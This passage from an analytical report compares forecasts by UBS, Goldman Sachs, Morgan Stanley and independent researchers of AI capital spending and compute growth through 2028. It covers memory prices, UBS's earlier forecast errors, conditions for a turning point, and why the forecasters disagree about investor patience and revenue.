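Higher memory prices could slow compute growth further. In September, according to TMTPost's *瑞银：全球AI领域资本支出2027年升至1.4万亿美元，九成增量来自内存涨价* (2026), UBS expected spending on memory to rise from $367 billion in 2026 to $923 billion in 2027, and all other AI spending to fall from $631 billion to $525 billion. The amount of compute added in 2027 would then be only 8–24% higher than in 2026. TrendForce's similar projection left implausibly little money for the rest of the server, and UBS's probably does too.

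Morgan Stanley's forecast is more favourable to compute growth. The bank expects capacity to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 in 2028, or 59% a year. If compute per watt also rises 40% a year, as it has at the largest sites, compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. The bank raised its capex forecast partly because GPUs had become about 20% more expensive and data centres were taking longer to build, neither of which adds compute.

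Goldman's forecasts depend heavily on the method used. In June, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026) reported three figures for hyperscalers' capex in 2027. Analysts on average expected $920 billion, 22% more than in 2026. Goldman's main case was $1.1 trillion, based on the share of GDP that railways and cars absorbed in their own booms. Its high case was $1.4 trillion, roughly the most that the companies' cash flow and the investment-grade bond market could fund. By September, analysts' average forecast had risen to Goldman's main case. UBS's chief economist, Arend Kapteyn, forecasts more than Goldman's high case, which would require companies to rely more on share sales or off-balance-sheet finance. He warns that public opposition could delay some of the spending. Goldman thinks the Democrats' election victories pose only limited risks to it, according to CNA's *AI to stay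 dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

### How UBS's earlier forecasts did

The forecasts in this table come from UBS's *CIO expects global AI spend to reach USD 480bn by 2026* (2025), UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (2025), UBS (2026) and Asianet Newsable.

| Date of forecast | AI capex in 2026 | AI capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $480bn | – |
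| November 2025 | $571bn | – |
| Mid-2026 | $820bn | $990bn |
| November 2026 | $1,000bn | $1,400bn |

If spending in 2026 comes to $1 trillion, the forecast UBS made less than two months before the year began will have been 43% too low. In November 2025, UBS's *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution* (2025) forecast spending of $1.3 trillion by 2030, but UBS now expects companies to pass that level in 2027.

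Higher prices explain part of the shortfall in UBS's November 2025 forecast. UBS's figures show memory spending rising by $296 billion in 2026, about two thirds of the shortfall. UBS therefore underestimated how much equipment companies would buy by much less than it underestimated their spending.

In July UBS was also forecasting a plateau in 2028. It expected hyperscalers' capex to grow 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. It has since raised its 2027 forecast but still expects growth to nearly stop in 2028. This is weak evidence that spending will level off then, because companies have often outspent UBS's forecasts. But all these errors date from a boom, so they can't show whether UBS would predict the end of one.

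### What would change UBS's mind

UBS lists three signs that AI investment is nearing a turning point and three developments that would make it reconsider its forecasts. The signs come first in the table.

| UBS's condition | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI labs' revenue growth slows a lot | OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months. Anthropic's growth fell to 47% a quarter, which is still very fast. |
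| Customers use less of the clouds' capacity | Cloud growth sped up from 82% to 103% at Google, 43% to 48% at Azure and 47% to 62% at Oracle. |
| AI gets cheaper but use doesn't grow enough to fill new capacity | OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices. Uber used up its yearly AI budget in one quarter, but only 12.6% of people in one survey used AI daily. |
| Better algorithms sharply reduce the compute needed | Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. |
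| Larger investments stop bringing matching gains in capability | Customers liked GPT-6.2 less than GPT-6, but that is only one release. |
| Worse financial conditions make hyperscalers less willing to invest | Borrowing costs have risen. Oracle has said when its capex will peak, while the four largest spenders raised their plans during the year. |

Only the condition on lab revenue looks partly met. That condition matters a lot because the two labs account for almost half of the largest cloud backlogs.

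These six conditions would affect AI progress differently. If better algorithms reduced the need for compute, spending could fall while models kept improving. If larger investments stopped improving the models, progress would slow first, and spending would slow as a result. Only a shortage of finance would clearly take compute away from labs that could still make good use of it.

### Why the forecasters disagree

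The forecasts differ most on investor patience. Nesov assumes that investors will want a transformative commercial success before they fund systems much larger than $140 billion. *AI in 2030* in effect argues that investors can pay years before they expect a return, as they have so far. The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that UBS thinks spending growth could peak in 2027 because of pressure on cash flow, and that investors expect free cash flow to turn positive in 2028. The expectation about cash flow partly assumes the slowdown, since cash flow recovers much more easily when capex stops growing. According to the argument about longer lead times, growth would slow even if investors were willing to wait.

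Revenue growth determines how long investors must stay patient. *AI in 2030* extrapolates revenue growth of 2–3-fold a year to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together already have annualised revenue of about $118 billion, so their revenue would fit this forecast even if it did little more than double by then. But revenue at that level wouldn't support a $770 billion training system. Whitfill and colleagues avoid the question of revenue growth by taking OpenAI's own spending plans as given.

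Prices matter most once spending stops growing. While budgets double every year, it makes little difference whether compute per dollar improves by 30% or 49% a year. With flat budgets, the compute added each year would double every 2.6 years at the lower rate and every 1.7 years at the higher one.

Automation of research could raise or lower spending. *AI in 2030* cites a simple economic model in which the prospect of automating all work justifies investing more than a tenth of world GDP in AI. Nesov makes an exception for the same possibility. But automated research could also lead to much more efficient algorithms, which could cause the drop in demand for compute that UBS warns of.

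The forecasters also express uncertainty in ways that are hard to compare. Lohn and Musser came close to giving a probability with a date when they called it "almost certain" that the old growth rate could not continue and expected a break by about 2025. Epoch AI's ranges for 2030 describe what suppliers could deliver, not what buyers will pay for. Nesov's forecast depends on whether AI succeeds commercially, and he doesn't say how likely that is. Goldman's cases show how widely spending could vary. None of these forecasts can be turned into a probability that compute growth will slow by 2028.
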